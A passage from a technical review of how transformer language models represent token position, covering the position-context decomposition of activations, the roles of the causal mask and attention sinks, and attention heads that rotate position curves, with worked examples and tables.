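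These tests concern how models use the table, not why training produces it. The explanations based on bounded length and layer normalisation remain conjecture. Gibson's measurements fit them, but near-constant lengths could also be a by-product of some other pressure. A direct test would be to train otherwise identical small models with and without layer normalisation, or with different penalties on vector length, and compare the curves. The OPT results show that a transformer doesn't need a periodic position table to work. The PCA plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because any smooth set of vectors whose similarity depends only on distance tends to produce wave-like components. GPT-2 small stands out more for how much of the table's variance three components hold than for the shape in the plot.

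## Separating position from context in hidden states

GPT-2 uses its position table only in the input to its first layer, and models with RoPE have no position table. In GPT-2's deeper layers, a token's vector mixes position with content. Finding a positional curve inside these networks therefore requires first separating the part of each activation that depends on position from the part that depends on the text.

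### Averaging over texts

The simplest way to separate position from context is to average the activations at one position, such as position 50, over thousands of unrelated texts. The content differs from text to text and mostly cancels, while anything due to position remains. *The Double Helix inside the NLP Transformer* extracted its helix by averaging over 1,000 sentences.

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, turned this idea into a full decomposition. At each layer, they split the activation $h_{c,t}$ of text $c$ at position $t$ into four parts:

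$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

With $C$ texts of $T$ tokens each, the first three parts are averages:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{CT}\sum_{c,t} h_{c,t}, \qquad \mathrm{pos}_t = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} h_{c,t} - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{ctx}_c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} h_{c,t} - \mu$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the same for every token. The positional mean vector $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average deviation from $\mu$ at position $t$, and the context mean $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average deviation from $\mu$ in text $c$. The residual is what remains, including most of what is specific to the individual token. Two-way analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits single numbers in the same way.

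Here is a made-up example with two texts, three positions and activations of only two dimensions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average | Context mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | (2, 6) | (6, 4) | (7, 5) | (5, 5) | (0, 2) |
| Text B | (2, 0) | (6, 2) | (7, 1) | (5, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Average | (2, 3) | (6, 3) | (7, 3) | $\mu$ = (5, 3) | |
| Positional mean vector | (−3, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | | |

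The positional means lie along the first axis and the context means along the second, so the two parts are at right angles. For text A at position 1, the three averages add up to (5, 3) + (−3, 0) + (0, 2) = (2, 5). The actual activation is (2, 6), which leaves a residual of (0, 1).

We can split any set of activations into position and context parts, so we learn about the model only from the size and shape of those parts.

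### The positional part in four models

Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to GPT-2 small, BERT, Llama 2 7B and a small version of BLOOM. BLOOM lowers attention scores as tokens get farther apart and, like Llama 2, adds no position vectors to the stream. Song and Zhong used samples of 512 tokens and left out the first token of each, because it attracts so much attention that it distorts the plots. Averaging over 6,400 samples shrinks the random, text-specific part of each positional average by a factor of about 80.

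The figures below are averages over layers, and the ranges cover different sets of text:

| Model | Directions in the positional part | Relative norm | Cosine similarity of positional and context parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 11.4–11.7 | 0.76–0.84 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BERT | 12.5–12.6 | 0.76–0.78 | 0.04–0.05 |
| BLOOM | 10.0–10.2 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Llama 2 | 8.7–9.4 | 0.07–0.21 | 0.19–0.32 |

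The first column gives the estimated rank, the number of directions that stand out from noise. In all four models, this rank is tiny compared with the dimension of the residual stream, which is 768 in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama 2.

The relative norm is the operator norm of the positional vectors divided by the operator norm of the full activations, with $\mu$ subtracted. An operator norm measures how much a set of vectors varies along its single strongest direction, so the ratio is not the share of a vector's length that comes from position. At the input to GPT-2 the ratio is 1.00, even though every vector there also contains a token embedding. The token embeddings vary in many directions and the positional vectors in few, so position determines the strongest one.

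The average for GPT-2 also doesn't show how the ratio changes with depth. On web text, the ratio stays above 0.97 up to layer 8, then falls to 0.48 at layer 11 and 0.08 at layer 12, the final layer. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position at that point because the next step is the prediction. In BLOOM and Llama 2, the ratio starts close to zero and jumps after the first layer, so the layers must create the positional part.

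Plotted on two principal components, the positional mean vectors trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, through most layers. The curve collapses in the last few layers, and BERT's has more and tighter loops than the other models'. In GPT-2, the curve gets much larger from layer to layer, so the layers at least add to the helix that the position table puts in the residual stream. Song and Zhong argue that the curve is not just this helix carried forward, because activations grow about elevenfold in length between layer 0 and layer 1 and are nearly orthogonal to the original embeddings afterwards. This is weaker evidence, because adding a long new vector to a short one makes the sum nearly orthogonal to the short one without removing it.

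The last column of the table measures interference between position and context. A cosine similarity of 0.05 corresponds to an angle of about 87 degrees, and 0.32 to about 71 degrees. Song and Zhong put the value for random directions at about 0.1, so position and context overlap more than chance would produce in BLOOM and Llama 2, but not in GPT-2 and BERT. The context means also cluster by document. In GPT-2, passages from the same document have an average similarity of 0.44, against 0.10 for passages from different documents. The gap is much smaller in Llama 2 on Wikipedia text, at 0.60 against 0.47.

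The positional curve doesn't depend on meaningful text. When Song and Zhong gave BLOOM sequences of random tokens, the rank estimate was still about 10 and the curve was still smooth. GPT-2's curve also persisted when the input changed from web text to computer code. The random-token test is more informative because it rules out the possibility that the curve reflects what people tend to write at the start or end of a passage.

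### Why a smooth curve needs few dimensions

Song and Zhong explain the low rank through smoothness. Let $G$ be the table of cosine similarities between positional mean vectors, with one row and one column per position. If $G$ changes only gradually from one entry to the next, they prove that a few slow cosine waves can reproduce it:

$$\frac{1}{T}\left\| G - F_k B (F_k B)^\top \right\|_{\mathrm{op}} \le \frac{6}{(8k)^m}\,\max\left|\Delta^{(m,m)}\tilde G\right|$$

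The $k$ columns of $F_k$ are cosine waves over the positions, ordered from slow to faster, and $B$ is a $k \times k$ matrix that mixes them. The left side is therefore the error of an approximation by a curve that consists of $k$ slow waves and occupies at most $k$ dimensions. On the right, $\tilde G$ is the similarity table extended by its mirror image to avoid jumps at the edges, and $\Delta^{(m,m)}$ measures how abruptly this extended table changes. For $m = 1$, it is computed on each $2 \times 2$ block of neighbouring entries by adding the two diagonal entries, subtracting the other two and multiplying by $T^2$. Higher $m$ repeats the operation. The smoother the table, the smaller the right side and the faster the error shrinks as more waves are allowed.

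The bound is loose. Suppose the positions go once around a circle, which takes only two dimensions. The largest entry of $\Delta^{(1,1)}\tilde G$ is then $4\pi^2$, or about 39. With ten waves, the theorem bounds the error at about 3, but approximating the whole table by zeros would give an error of only 0.5. A larger $m$ doesn't help, because the mirrored table has kinks at its edges. So the theorem explains why smooth curves tend to need few dimensions, but it doesn't predict the figure of 11 for GPT-2.

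Song and Zhong applied a two-dimensional cosine transform to GPT-2's similarity table, which splits it into waves of different frequencies. The three lowest frequencies in each direction account for 95.4 per cent of the total, and the ten lowest for 99.7 per cent. The fixed sine waves of the original transformer are less concentrated at low frequencies, so a learned curve of this kind isn't simply a copy of them.

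### From smoothness to local attention

Many attention heads attend mostly to nearby tokens. The usual explanation is that nearby words are the most useful for predicting the next one. Song and Zhong offer another, for which they first split the attention score itself. If $c_i$ stands for the context mean and the residual of token $i$ together, and one ignores the global mean and the scaling factor, the score is a sum of four terms:

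$$\mathrm{pos}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathrm{pos}_j + \mathrm{pos}_i^\top W_{QK}\,c_j + c_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathrm{pos}_j + c_i^\top W_{QK}\,c_j$$

The first term depends only on the two positions, and the last only on the content. In GPT-2, the first term dominates in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens. In induction heads, the last term directs attention to the earlier copy of the current token or to the token after that copy, so these heads match tokens rather than memorise distances.

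The argument for local attention starts from the fact that the positional mean vectors change smoothly with position. Multiplying them by a matrix doesn't introduce jumps, so the positional term of the score is smooth too. If this term is highest when a token attends to itself, it must also be high for the tokens just before it. After softmax, most of the attention goes to the current token and those just before it.

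Song and Zhong found that the term is largest at the current token for over 80 per cent of positions in more than 43 per cent of GPT-2's 144 heads, mostly in early layers. They added the global mean to the positional vectors for this test because it helped the heads pass. A head can also pass without any peak in the curve. A token can't attend to later tokens, so the current position is always the last one available, and a score that keeps rising with position would pass for every token. Smoothness can explain why attention spreads to neighbours once the peak is in the right place, but the peak's location still has to be learned in training.

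Because position and context are nearly orthogonal, an attention head can treat them separately. Song and Zhong found that in many heads the QK matrix is roughly the sum of a block of about 20 dimensions, which acts on the positional subspace, and a diagonal part, which compares tokens. They also proved that if the position and context vectors are nearly orthogonal, a head can combine up to four such pieces, one for each term of the attention score, with errors proportional to the overlap between the two sets of vectors.

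### A model without a smooth curve

Transformers don't always learn smooth positional structure. Song and Zhong trained a small four-layer transformer to add two numbers of five to ten digits, one character at a time. Its positional similarity table has many breaks, and the ten lowest frequencies explain only about half of it, compared with more than 99 per cent in GPT-2. The model was over 99 per cent accurate on lengths it had seen in training, but only 8 to 11 per cent accurate on numbers of two, three and four digits. A version with RoPE also had breaks in its table and did only somewhat better on these shorter numbers, with 13 to 39 per cent accuracy.

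Song and Zhong believe the lack of smoothness itself prevents such models from generalising to other lengths. The experiment can't establish this, because a model that has only seen five to ten digits may fail on shorter numbers for many reasons. Part of the jaggedness may simply come from where the symbols fall. The plus sign can only appear at positions 6 to 11 in these strings, so averaging can't separate content from position. Unlike in prose, moving one position along a number also changes what a digit means, because each place is worth a tenth of the one before.

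### What averaging hides

The same problem affects ordinary text, though less severely. Documents often open with titles, dates or names, so if every sample starts at the beginning of a document, the positional mean vectors for those positions contain some of this content. The random-token results for BLOOM suggest that this is not the main source of the curve, at least in that model. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) found that in Llama models, the effect of absolute position on attention scores was almost the same for random tokens as for Wikipedia text.

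A more serious limitation is that averaging by token position removes anything that depends on position and content together, such as the character count. At token position 500, one text may have just started a new line while another is about to end one. Averaging blends the two, so even a strong counting curve would almost vanish from the positional part and end up in the residual. Finding it requires averaging over tokens with the same character count, as Gurnee and colleagues did. Song and Zhong acknowledge that the residual isn't negligible and leave its structure to future work.

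*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures how much an additive split of task and token effects misses. It compares an additive model with one that has a separate average for every combination of task and token. The interaction share is the fraction of the explained variance that only the second model captures. In the two-text example above, position contributes 28 to the total sum of squares, context 24 and the residual 4, so the interaction share is 4/56, or 7 per cent. This share is harder to measure for position in ordinary text, because each text has only one token at each position, and the residual mixes true interactions with the effect of that token's identity. Separating the two would require the same tokens at several positions in several contexts.

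*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) studies the interactions between inputs. For tasks with three inputs, it splits the activation at the last token into a mean, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and a term for all three together. It examines the shape of the interaction terms and their causal role in different layers. A similar study of position and content could show whether the positional curve bends or rotates depending on the text, which an average over texts can't show.

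### Weak positional parts in newer models

Llama 2's relative norm of 0.07 to 0.21 is weak evidence about the curve, and it doesn't show that position hardly matters in models with RoPE. In most of the layers that Song and Zhong list, a single direction holds almost all the variance of the positional part, and the ratio barely changes with depth. A few positions with extremely long vectors would produce this pattern. Ruscio and colleagues found that in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B the vector at the first position is about 14 times as long as a typical one further along. Song and Zhong had removed the first token, so the long vectors would have to come from other early tokens, and nobody has checked whether they do.

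When Ning and colleagues averaged LLaMa-7B's activations by position, the pattern was less clear than GPT-2's. However, they used 64 texts for LLaMa, which reduces text-specific noise by only a factor of 8, and the remaining noise could easily hide a weak positional curve.

A small positional part can still be essential. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, used the same kind of averaging with 32,000 samples on several newer models. They then removed parts of the vectors that attention heads copy from the first few tokens and measured perplexity, where lower is better:

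| Model | Intact | Whole positional average removed | Only its deviation from $\mu$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.74 | 17.20 | over 1,000 |
| Yi-9B | 7.08 | 37.92 | over 1,000 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7.97 | 9.51 | 217.13 |

Removing the same deviation from tokens 32 to 256 did no harm. The last column overstates how much position matters. It removes only the deviation from the global mean, while the middle column removes the whole positional average, which is the mean plus the deviation. The middle column removes more but does far less damage, so most of the damage in the last column must come from what remains. Removing only the deviation leaves the first tokens with the mean of ordinary tokens, an unnatural combination that other tokens then copy in large amounts. The middle column is a fairer estimate, and it still shows a real loss in Llama-3 and Yi and a small one in Qwen1.5.

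The positional signal in these models is also uneven. Ruscio and colleagues measured the share of variation in attention scores that absolute position explains beyond the distance between tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B the share is 0.30 for the first five positions, 0.08 for the next seven and less than 0.02 after position 25. Removing the one direction that best predicts position from Llama-3.2-1B reduced the effect by only 3 per cent, so the signal is spread over many directions, and a spiral on two principal components would miss most of it.

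Newer models may also rely less on the positional term that Song and Zhong found in GPT-2's local heads. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) scored every head in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on whether its attention follows positions or particular tokens, and most follow tokens. These scores measure something different from the 43 per cent in GPT-2, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Evidence from image models suggests that a weak positional part in one layer may be temporary. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) reports that vision models with RoPE build up positional information throughout the network, and that later layers can restore it when early layers lack it.

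## How models infer position without position embeddings

BLOOM and Llama 2 add no position vectors to the residual stream, but their activations have a positional component after the first layer. Two sources of this component are the causal mask and the first token of the text, which many heads attend to heavily.

### How the mask breaks the symmetry

Plain attention ignores word order (Li's identity). *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (Cirrincione, 2026) proves that a transformer without a position signal therefore can't solve any task that depends on word order. The theorem is stated for all transformers, but its proof leaves out the causal mask. The result therefore holds for models such as BERT, in which every token attends to every other, but not for models that generate text from left to right.

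A causal mask lets the token at position $t$ attend to only $t$ tokens, itself included. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over them, and the vectors $v_i$ that it copies have independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. The head's output is

$$o_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i$$

and each entry of it has variance $t \times 1/t^2 = 1/t$. That is 1 at the first position, 0.5 at the second and 0.25 at the fourth. The length of the output therefore reflects how many tokens came before, although nothing in the input does.

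The direction of the output also changes predictably with position. The averages at an earlier position $s$ and a later position $t$ have $s$ vectors in common, so their cosine similarity is about $\sqrt{s/t}$. Position 4 has a similarity of 0.89 with position 5 and 0.5 with position 16.

One such layer provides a token count but not token order. The blog post *Where Am I?* gives the example of "dog bites man" and "bites dog man". Both phrases end in "man", which attends to the same set of tokens in each, so a single layer predicts the same next word. A second layer can distinguish the two orders because the first layer makes the vector for "bites" an average over two tokens in "dog bites man" and over one token in "bites dog man".

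### Training without a position signal

The best-known early study is from 2022. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained language models from scratch with no position signal and compared them with models that had one. The last row of the table is ALiBi, the distance penalty that BLOOM uses. The figures are perplexities:

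| Position signal | WikiText-103, 247M parameters | The Pile, 125M parameters | The Pile, 1.3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.97 | 22.15 | 13.10 |
| Learned table | 20.42 | 22.04 | 13.05 |
| Fixed sine waves | 20.16 | 21.49 | 12.93 |
| ALiBi | 19.71 | 19.94 | 12.51 |

The model without position embeddings always performs worst, but it is close to the model with learned position embeddings. Its gap to ALiBi shrinks as models grow and widens as texts get longer, from 0.33 at 256 tokens to 0.81 at 2,048.

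Haviv and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each layer's activations to predict the token's position, from 0 to 1,023. At the first layer it did no better than guessing. Within four layers it could estimate the position, and by the middle of the 24-layer model it did about as well as on the model with a learned table. Its predictions got worse in the last layers of every model.

They also shuffled all the tokens before a chosen token, which raised the prediction loss on that token from about 4 to about 11. They take this as evidence that the model uses the positional information the probe found, but it is better evidence that the model depends on word order, since shuffling also breaks up phrases and produces text unlike anything in training. The evidence for the role of the causal mask is stronger. When Haviv and colleagues trained models without the causal mask to fill in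 hidden words, perplexity was 147.18 with no position signal and 4.06 with learned position embeddings.

### Shrinking length

Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, proposed that the shrinking variance encodes position. At initialisation the attention scores are all close to zero, so softmax spreads attention almost evenly, as in the worked example. They derive a variance of $d^2\sigma^4/t$ for each entry of the attention output at position $t$, where $d$ is the dimension of the residual stream and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the initial weights. They also fed random vectors to a frozen, untrained model and trained a probe to predict each vector's position out of 512. The probe improved as they added layers to the model.

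The position signal consists only of length, but it survives layer normalisation because attention adds its output to the token's own vector, whose variance is the same at every position. Normalisation gives every sum the same length, but the share that comes from attention still changes with position. With Chi and colleagues' settings ($d = 768$, $\sigma = 0.02$), the attention output makes up about $236/(236+t)$ of the variance at position $t$, which is nearly all of it at the first token, half at position 236 and 32 per cent at position 512. Some coordinates receive more from attention than others, and their typical size falls as $t$ grows, which a later layer can detect.

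After Chi and colleagues trained a model on web text, the variance in its lowest layer still fell with position much as the formula predicts, but the higher layers deviated from the formula. The researchers suggest that these higher layers rely more on meaning than on position.

### Changing direction

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, look at direction instead. They trained six-layer models without position signals on four tasks with short strings of digits, such as addition and reversal. For each token, they took all pairs of tokens up to it and counted how often the nearer one had the more similar vector. A score of 1 means that similarity always falls with distance, and 0.5 is what random vectors would give. They computed the same kind of score for vector length, to see whether the lengths are in order.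 These are the results for reversing a number, with inputs of up to 22 tokens:

| Clue | Model | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Untrained | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Similarity | Trained | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Length | Untrained | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Length | Trained | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

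Similarity to the last token and length are both clues to position before training, and similarity persists better through training. A control model without a causal mask showed no such pattern. When Zuo and colleagues trained probes on one clue at a time, similarity predicted position better than length in almost every layer, though neither was fully accurate.

The worked example suggests why similarity might be the more useful clue. Before normalisation, the expected dot product between the averages at $s$ and $t$ is $1/t$ per entry, whatever the earlier position $s$ is, so a head that compares these vectors directly would on average score near and distant tokens the same. Normalisation weakens the length clue by removing the lengths, but it also turns the dot product into $\sqrt{s/t}$, which rises as the earlier token gets closer, so attention can use similarity to infer position.

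Later theory supports this. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Behind RoPE*, prove that the causal mask can produce position-dependent attention scores even without learned parameters, and that these scores tend to favour nearby tokens. But *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) finds that the mask biases attention towards early tokens across many layers, because deeper layers attend to representations of those tokens that contain more and more context. The two results are compatible because attention can favour nearby tokens within one layer while early tokens gain influence over many layers.

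### Why neither clue gives a fixed curve

In the worked example, the vectors get shorter with position, which is a magnitude code. Their direction also changes gradually, but the path is different for every text because it consists of averages of that text's own vectors. Across many texts, the vectors at any given position average to zero. Those at position 50 are shorter than those at position 5 but point in all directions, so a linear probe cannot read position from their length. Chi and colleagues' probe had a nonlinear layer. In untrained models, Zuo and colleagues' probe did poorly when it received the whole vector, and they conclude that such models contain relative but no fixed absolute position.

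By contrast, BLOOM's positional mean vectors form a smooth curve even on random tokens. A curve can remain after averaging over texts only if all the texts share something that produces it, and the mask alone doesn't provide this.

Gibson calls such learned vectors emergent positional embeddings and argues that they should be nearly constant in length, for the same reason as GPT-2's position table. A model could have separate ones for token position, sentence number and paragraph number, each with its own constant length. Gibson's argument implies that models encode position in direction and avoid magnitude, but this is a prediction based on an incentive, and the post measures only GPT-2's table. An earlier post, *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, also uses the term. It describes a few hours' work on GPT-2 small, looking for an embedding of a word's index rather than its token's index.

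### The first token as an anchor

The shared element may be the first token. In many models it is a special beginning-of-sequence marker (often called BOS) that is the same in every text. *What are you sinking?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2025) puts its usual share of attention at 30 to 40 per cent, whatever the text is about. Researchers call a token that attracts so much attention an attention sink.

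A sink can turn the count of earlier tokens into a vector that doesn't depend on the text. Suppose a head gives the first token $k$ times as much weight as any other token. At position $t$, the first token's share of the attention is

$$w_t = \frac{k}{k + t - 1}$$

Let $b$ be what the head copies from the first token and $m$ the average of what it copies from the others. Averaged over texts, the output is $m + w_t(b - m)$, which lies on a straight line from $b$ to $m$. A single head therefore produces a magnitude direction. Two heads with different values of $k$ produce a bend:

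| Position | Share of first token, $k = 1$ | Share of first token, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| 101 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 1,001 | 0.001 | 0.09 |

The first head separates the first dozen positions and the second separates positions in the hundreds. If the two heads write to different directions, the positions lie on a bent path in a plane, and more heads would add more dimensions. It is a conjecture that trained models build their positional curves this way. The mechanism also requires the first token's share of attention to fall with position, since the output of a head that always gave it 35 per cent would not indicate position.

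It is less clear why the first token attracts so much attention. *What are you sinking?* attributes it partly to RoPE, which leaves position 0 unrotated. This explanation is weak because, under RoPE, positions affect attention scores only through their differences, so starting the numbering at 100 would leave the scores unchanged.

Later experiments by Ruscio and colleagues suggest that the BOS marker itself attracts attention. When they moved BOS to position 8, some heads gave that position an average of 92 per cent of their attention in Llama-3.2-1B and 94 per cent in Mistral-7B. Replacing BOS with a random uncommon token reduced attention to position 0 to below 5 per cent in Llama and below 40 per cent in Mistral. Position also matters, since some heads in Llama still gave position 0 up to 59 per cent of their attention when BOS was at position 8. Qwen2.5-3B adds no BOS, and its attention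 sink forms on whatever token comes first.

The first token can serve as a stable reference because the mask lets it attend only to itself, so its vector at every layer depends only on its own embedding. In Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, Ruscio and colleagues found no variation in this vector across eight prompts that began with BOS. In Qwen, some heads copy different content depending on the first token, whose identity explained 91 and 86 per cent of the variance along the main output direction of two heads in layer 5.

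### Absolute position in models with RoPE

RoPE is meant to make attention depend on position only through the distance between tokens, but the causal mask makes it depend on absolute position too. The token at position $t$ can attend to $t$ tokens, including itself, so softmax divides each exponentiated score by a sum of $t$ terms. The attention weights therefore depend on $t$ even if the scores depend only on distance. As a result, heads write different mixtures at different positions, which adds information about position to the residual stream.

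To measure this effect, Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask from trained models, without retraining them, and calculated the share of variation that absolute position still explained beyond what distance explained. For the first five positions, this share fell from 0.30 to 0.11 in Llama-3.2-3B, from 0.31 to 0.16 in Mistral-7B and from 0.25 to 0.05 in Qwen2.5-3B. They attribute the part that disappears to the softmax sum and the part that remains to position information in the residual stream.

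That split is doubtful for two reasons. First, they describe their measure as a fit to the scores before softmax, which the sum can affect only through what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so the mask's contribution is hard to separate from the stream's. Second, their estimates conflict. In Mistral, 12 per cent of the effect remains by one calculation, while another gives at least half in every layer. The finding that the mask matters a great deal at early positions holds either way.

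The evidence that the first token plays a part is also mixed. In Llama-3.2-3B without the mask, replacing the BOS embedding with that of a random token lowered the remaining effect at the first five positions by 40 per cent. But without the mask the first token attends to the whole text, so this doesn't directly test the idea of a fixed reference vector. Replacing the first token's vector with a mid-text average at every layer raised the effect by 28 per cent. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the 52 heads that attend most to the first token lowered the effect by 8 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for 52 random heads.

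### Early and late in a text

All these mechanisms separate early positions much better than late ones. In the worked example, the difference between one position and the next shrinks quickly:

| Position $t$ | Variance | Drop in variance at the next token | Angle to the next average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 45° |
| 4 | 0.25 | 20% | 27° |
| 25 | 0.04 | 4% | 11° |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% | 6° |
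| 500 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 3° |

Even under these ideal conditions, the 768 entries of one vector determine its variance only to within about 5 per cent. A position estimate based on the vector's length would therefore be off by about one token at position 20 and about 25 tokens at position 500.

Trained models show the same decline. Haviv and colleagues' probe was accurate at the start of a text and less precise further on. Chi and colleagues attribute this to the flattening of the $1/t$ curve and warn that models without a position signal may have trouble with very long inputs. Zuo and colleagues' high similarity scores are weak evidence about this decline, because their strings had at most 22 tokens, and at that length neighbouring averages are still 12 degrees apart. In models with RoPE, absolute position explains little of the variation in attention scores after position 25 and less than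 half a per cent after position 200, where the heads attend mostly by distance and content.

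## How attention heads compute relative offsets by rotating position vectors

If positions lie on a curve, an attention head can use it to find the token a fixed number of places back. The position-only term of the attention score is $\mathrm{pos}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathrm{pos}_j$, where $i$ is the current token and $j$ an earlier one. As Halvdansson points out, if $W_{QK}$ left the vectors unchanged, this term would be the dot product of the two position vectors. If those vectors all had the same length, each token would score highest with itself. To look back $k$ places, $W_{QK}$ has to shift the position vectors $k$ places along the curve.

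### One rotation for every position

Suppose position $i$ sits on a circle at the angle $\omega i$, so that its vector is $p_i = (\cos\omega i,\ \sin\omega i)$. Rotating the circle by $\omega k$ turns the vector for $j$ into the vector for $j+k$, whatever $j$ is. If $W_{QK}$ is this rotation, written $R_k$, the score is

$$p_i^\top R_k\,p_j = p_i\cdot p_{j+k} = \cos\big(\omega(i-j-k)\big)$$

The attention score depends only on the offset $i-j$ and peaks when the offset is $k$. When $k=1$, the head is a previous-token head. The same computation can compare two different quantities that lie on matching curves, as boundary heads do with the character count and the line width.

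With a period of 150 tokens, $\omega$ is 2.4 degrees per token. Position 10 is at 24 degrees and position 11 is at 26.4, so a rotation of 2.4 degrees maps position 10 to position 11. The same rotation maps position 100, at 240 degrees, to position 101.

The peak is in the right place but almost flat. The target token scores 1, its neighbours score 0.9991, and a token ten places away still scores 0.91. Softmax can sharpen the peak if long position vectors or large weights in $W_{QK}$ multiply the scores by a large factor $\beta$. The target then receives $e^{\beta(1-0.9991)}$ times the weight of each neighbour. With $\beta = 10$ that ratio is only 1.009, and the token ten places away still gets 42 per cent of the target's weight. A ratio of 10 requires a $\beta$ of about 2,600. At that setting, an error of 0.001 in the score changes a token's weight by a factor of 13, so any token content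 that leaks into the two position directions would outweigh the position signal.

Faster circles are a cheaper solution. On a circle with a period of 6, neighbours are 60 degrees apart and easy to separate, but every sixth token looks the same. A head can add up the scores from several circles, with one rotation for each:

| Places from the target | 0 | 1 | 6 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
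| Period 150 | 1 | 0.9991 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| Period 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 | 1 |
| Average of periods 150, 30 and 6 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.77 |

With all three circles combined, a multiplier of 13 gives the target ten times the weight of its neighbour. The extra circles take up more dimensions and bend the curve more sharply, which is one way to build a rippled curve.

### When a linear map can slide a curve along itself

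For most curves, no single matrix $A$ satisfies $A\,p_i = p_{i+1}$ for every $i$. Such a matrix exists only if every linear relation among the position vectors still holds when each vector is replaced by the next one. Suppose positions are unevenly spaced on a circle, at 0, 90 and 120 degrees. The steps from 0 to 90 and from 90 to 120 determine $A$ completely, and this $A$ sends the point at 120 degrees to a point half as far from the origin, which is off the circle. If each value has its own direction, there are no relations to preserve and a shift always exists, but that code needs one dimension per value.

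A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street derives every possible position scheme that acts on queries and keys, provided the scheme is linear, changes continuously and depends only on the distance between tokens. Under these conditions, shifting by $s$ and then by $t$ must equal shifting by $s+t$, so a shift by $t$ must have the form $e^{tG}$ for some fixed matrix $G$. This gives the same mixture of sine waves, exponentials and powers of $t$ as for a position table.

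The powers of $t$ matter for GPT-2's helix because a helix moves along its axis as it rotates. Multiplying by a matrix cannot add a constant to $t$ alone, but it can turn $(t, 1)$ into $(t+1, 1)$ by adding the second entry to the first. A head can therefore shift the helix along itself exactly only if the vectors it reads also contain a constant component. In practice the shift doesn't have to be exact, because the right token only has to score well above the others before the softmax.

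The fixed sine waves of the original transformer meet the condition by design. Each pair of coordinates traces a circle at its own speed as the position increases, and *Position Information in Transformers*, a survey from 2021, notes that the dot product of two such vectors depends only on the distance between them. *CAPE* (2021) writes the shift as $E(n+m) = S^m E(n)$, where $E(n)$ is the vector for position $n$ and $S$ is a fixed matrix. Denk, in *Linear Relationships in the Transformer’s Positional Encoding*, proves that the matrix has 2×2 rotation blocks along its diagonal and doesn't depend on the position. He also quotes the designers, who chose sine waves because they expected this property to make attention by relative position easy to learn. Each head that uses the rotation still has to learn it separately.

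### Previous-token heads in GPT-2

GPT-2 has to learn both its position curve and any rotation of it. In 2023, Yedidia tested whether previous-token heads in GPT-2 small rotate the current position's row of the position table onto the preceding row, which would require the two rows to differ. He replaced the rows with averages over groups of ten, so that the ten tokens in each group had identical position vectors, and the model's output hardly changed. When asked to repeat "apple orange" or "orange apple", the model still gave the correct first word a probability above 99 per cent. Performance started to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

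The attention patterns of the three main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11 (layer and head, counting from zero), also stayed nearly the same. None of these heads can be looking up the preceding row of the table, because that row was often identical to the current one.

The missing precision comes from the causal mask, as it does in models with no position signal. When Yedidia stopped every fifth token from attending to the previous token in layers 0 to 3, he disrupted L4H11's attention pattern even though the position table was intact. He attributes this to heads in the earliest layers, which spread their attention over all previous tokens and so write new position information into the residual stream. To isolate this information, he fed the model a single word repeated 1,024 times and subtracted the average activation. At layer 2, the remainder is again a helix. It lies in almost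 the same three-dimensional subspace as the original, with angles of 8 to 10 degrees between the two, but follows a different path. The choice of word makes almost no difference.

Early previous-token heads depend on this rebuilt curve. Averaging it in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damaged L2H2. But L2H2's raw scores, before the mask and softmax, don't peak at the previous token. Near the current position they keep rising towards later tokens, except for a dip at the current token. Yedidia concludes that the head compares each token with the tangent to the helix, the direction in which the curve is heading, rather than with a point on it. The mask removes all later tokens and the dip lowers the current token's score, so the previous token has the highest score left.

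On a circle with a period of 150, the two methods give these scores:

| Tokens back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation onto the previous position | 0.9991 | 1 | 0.9991 | 0.9965 |
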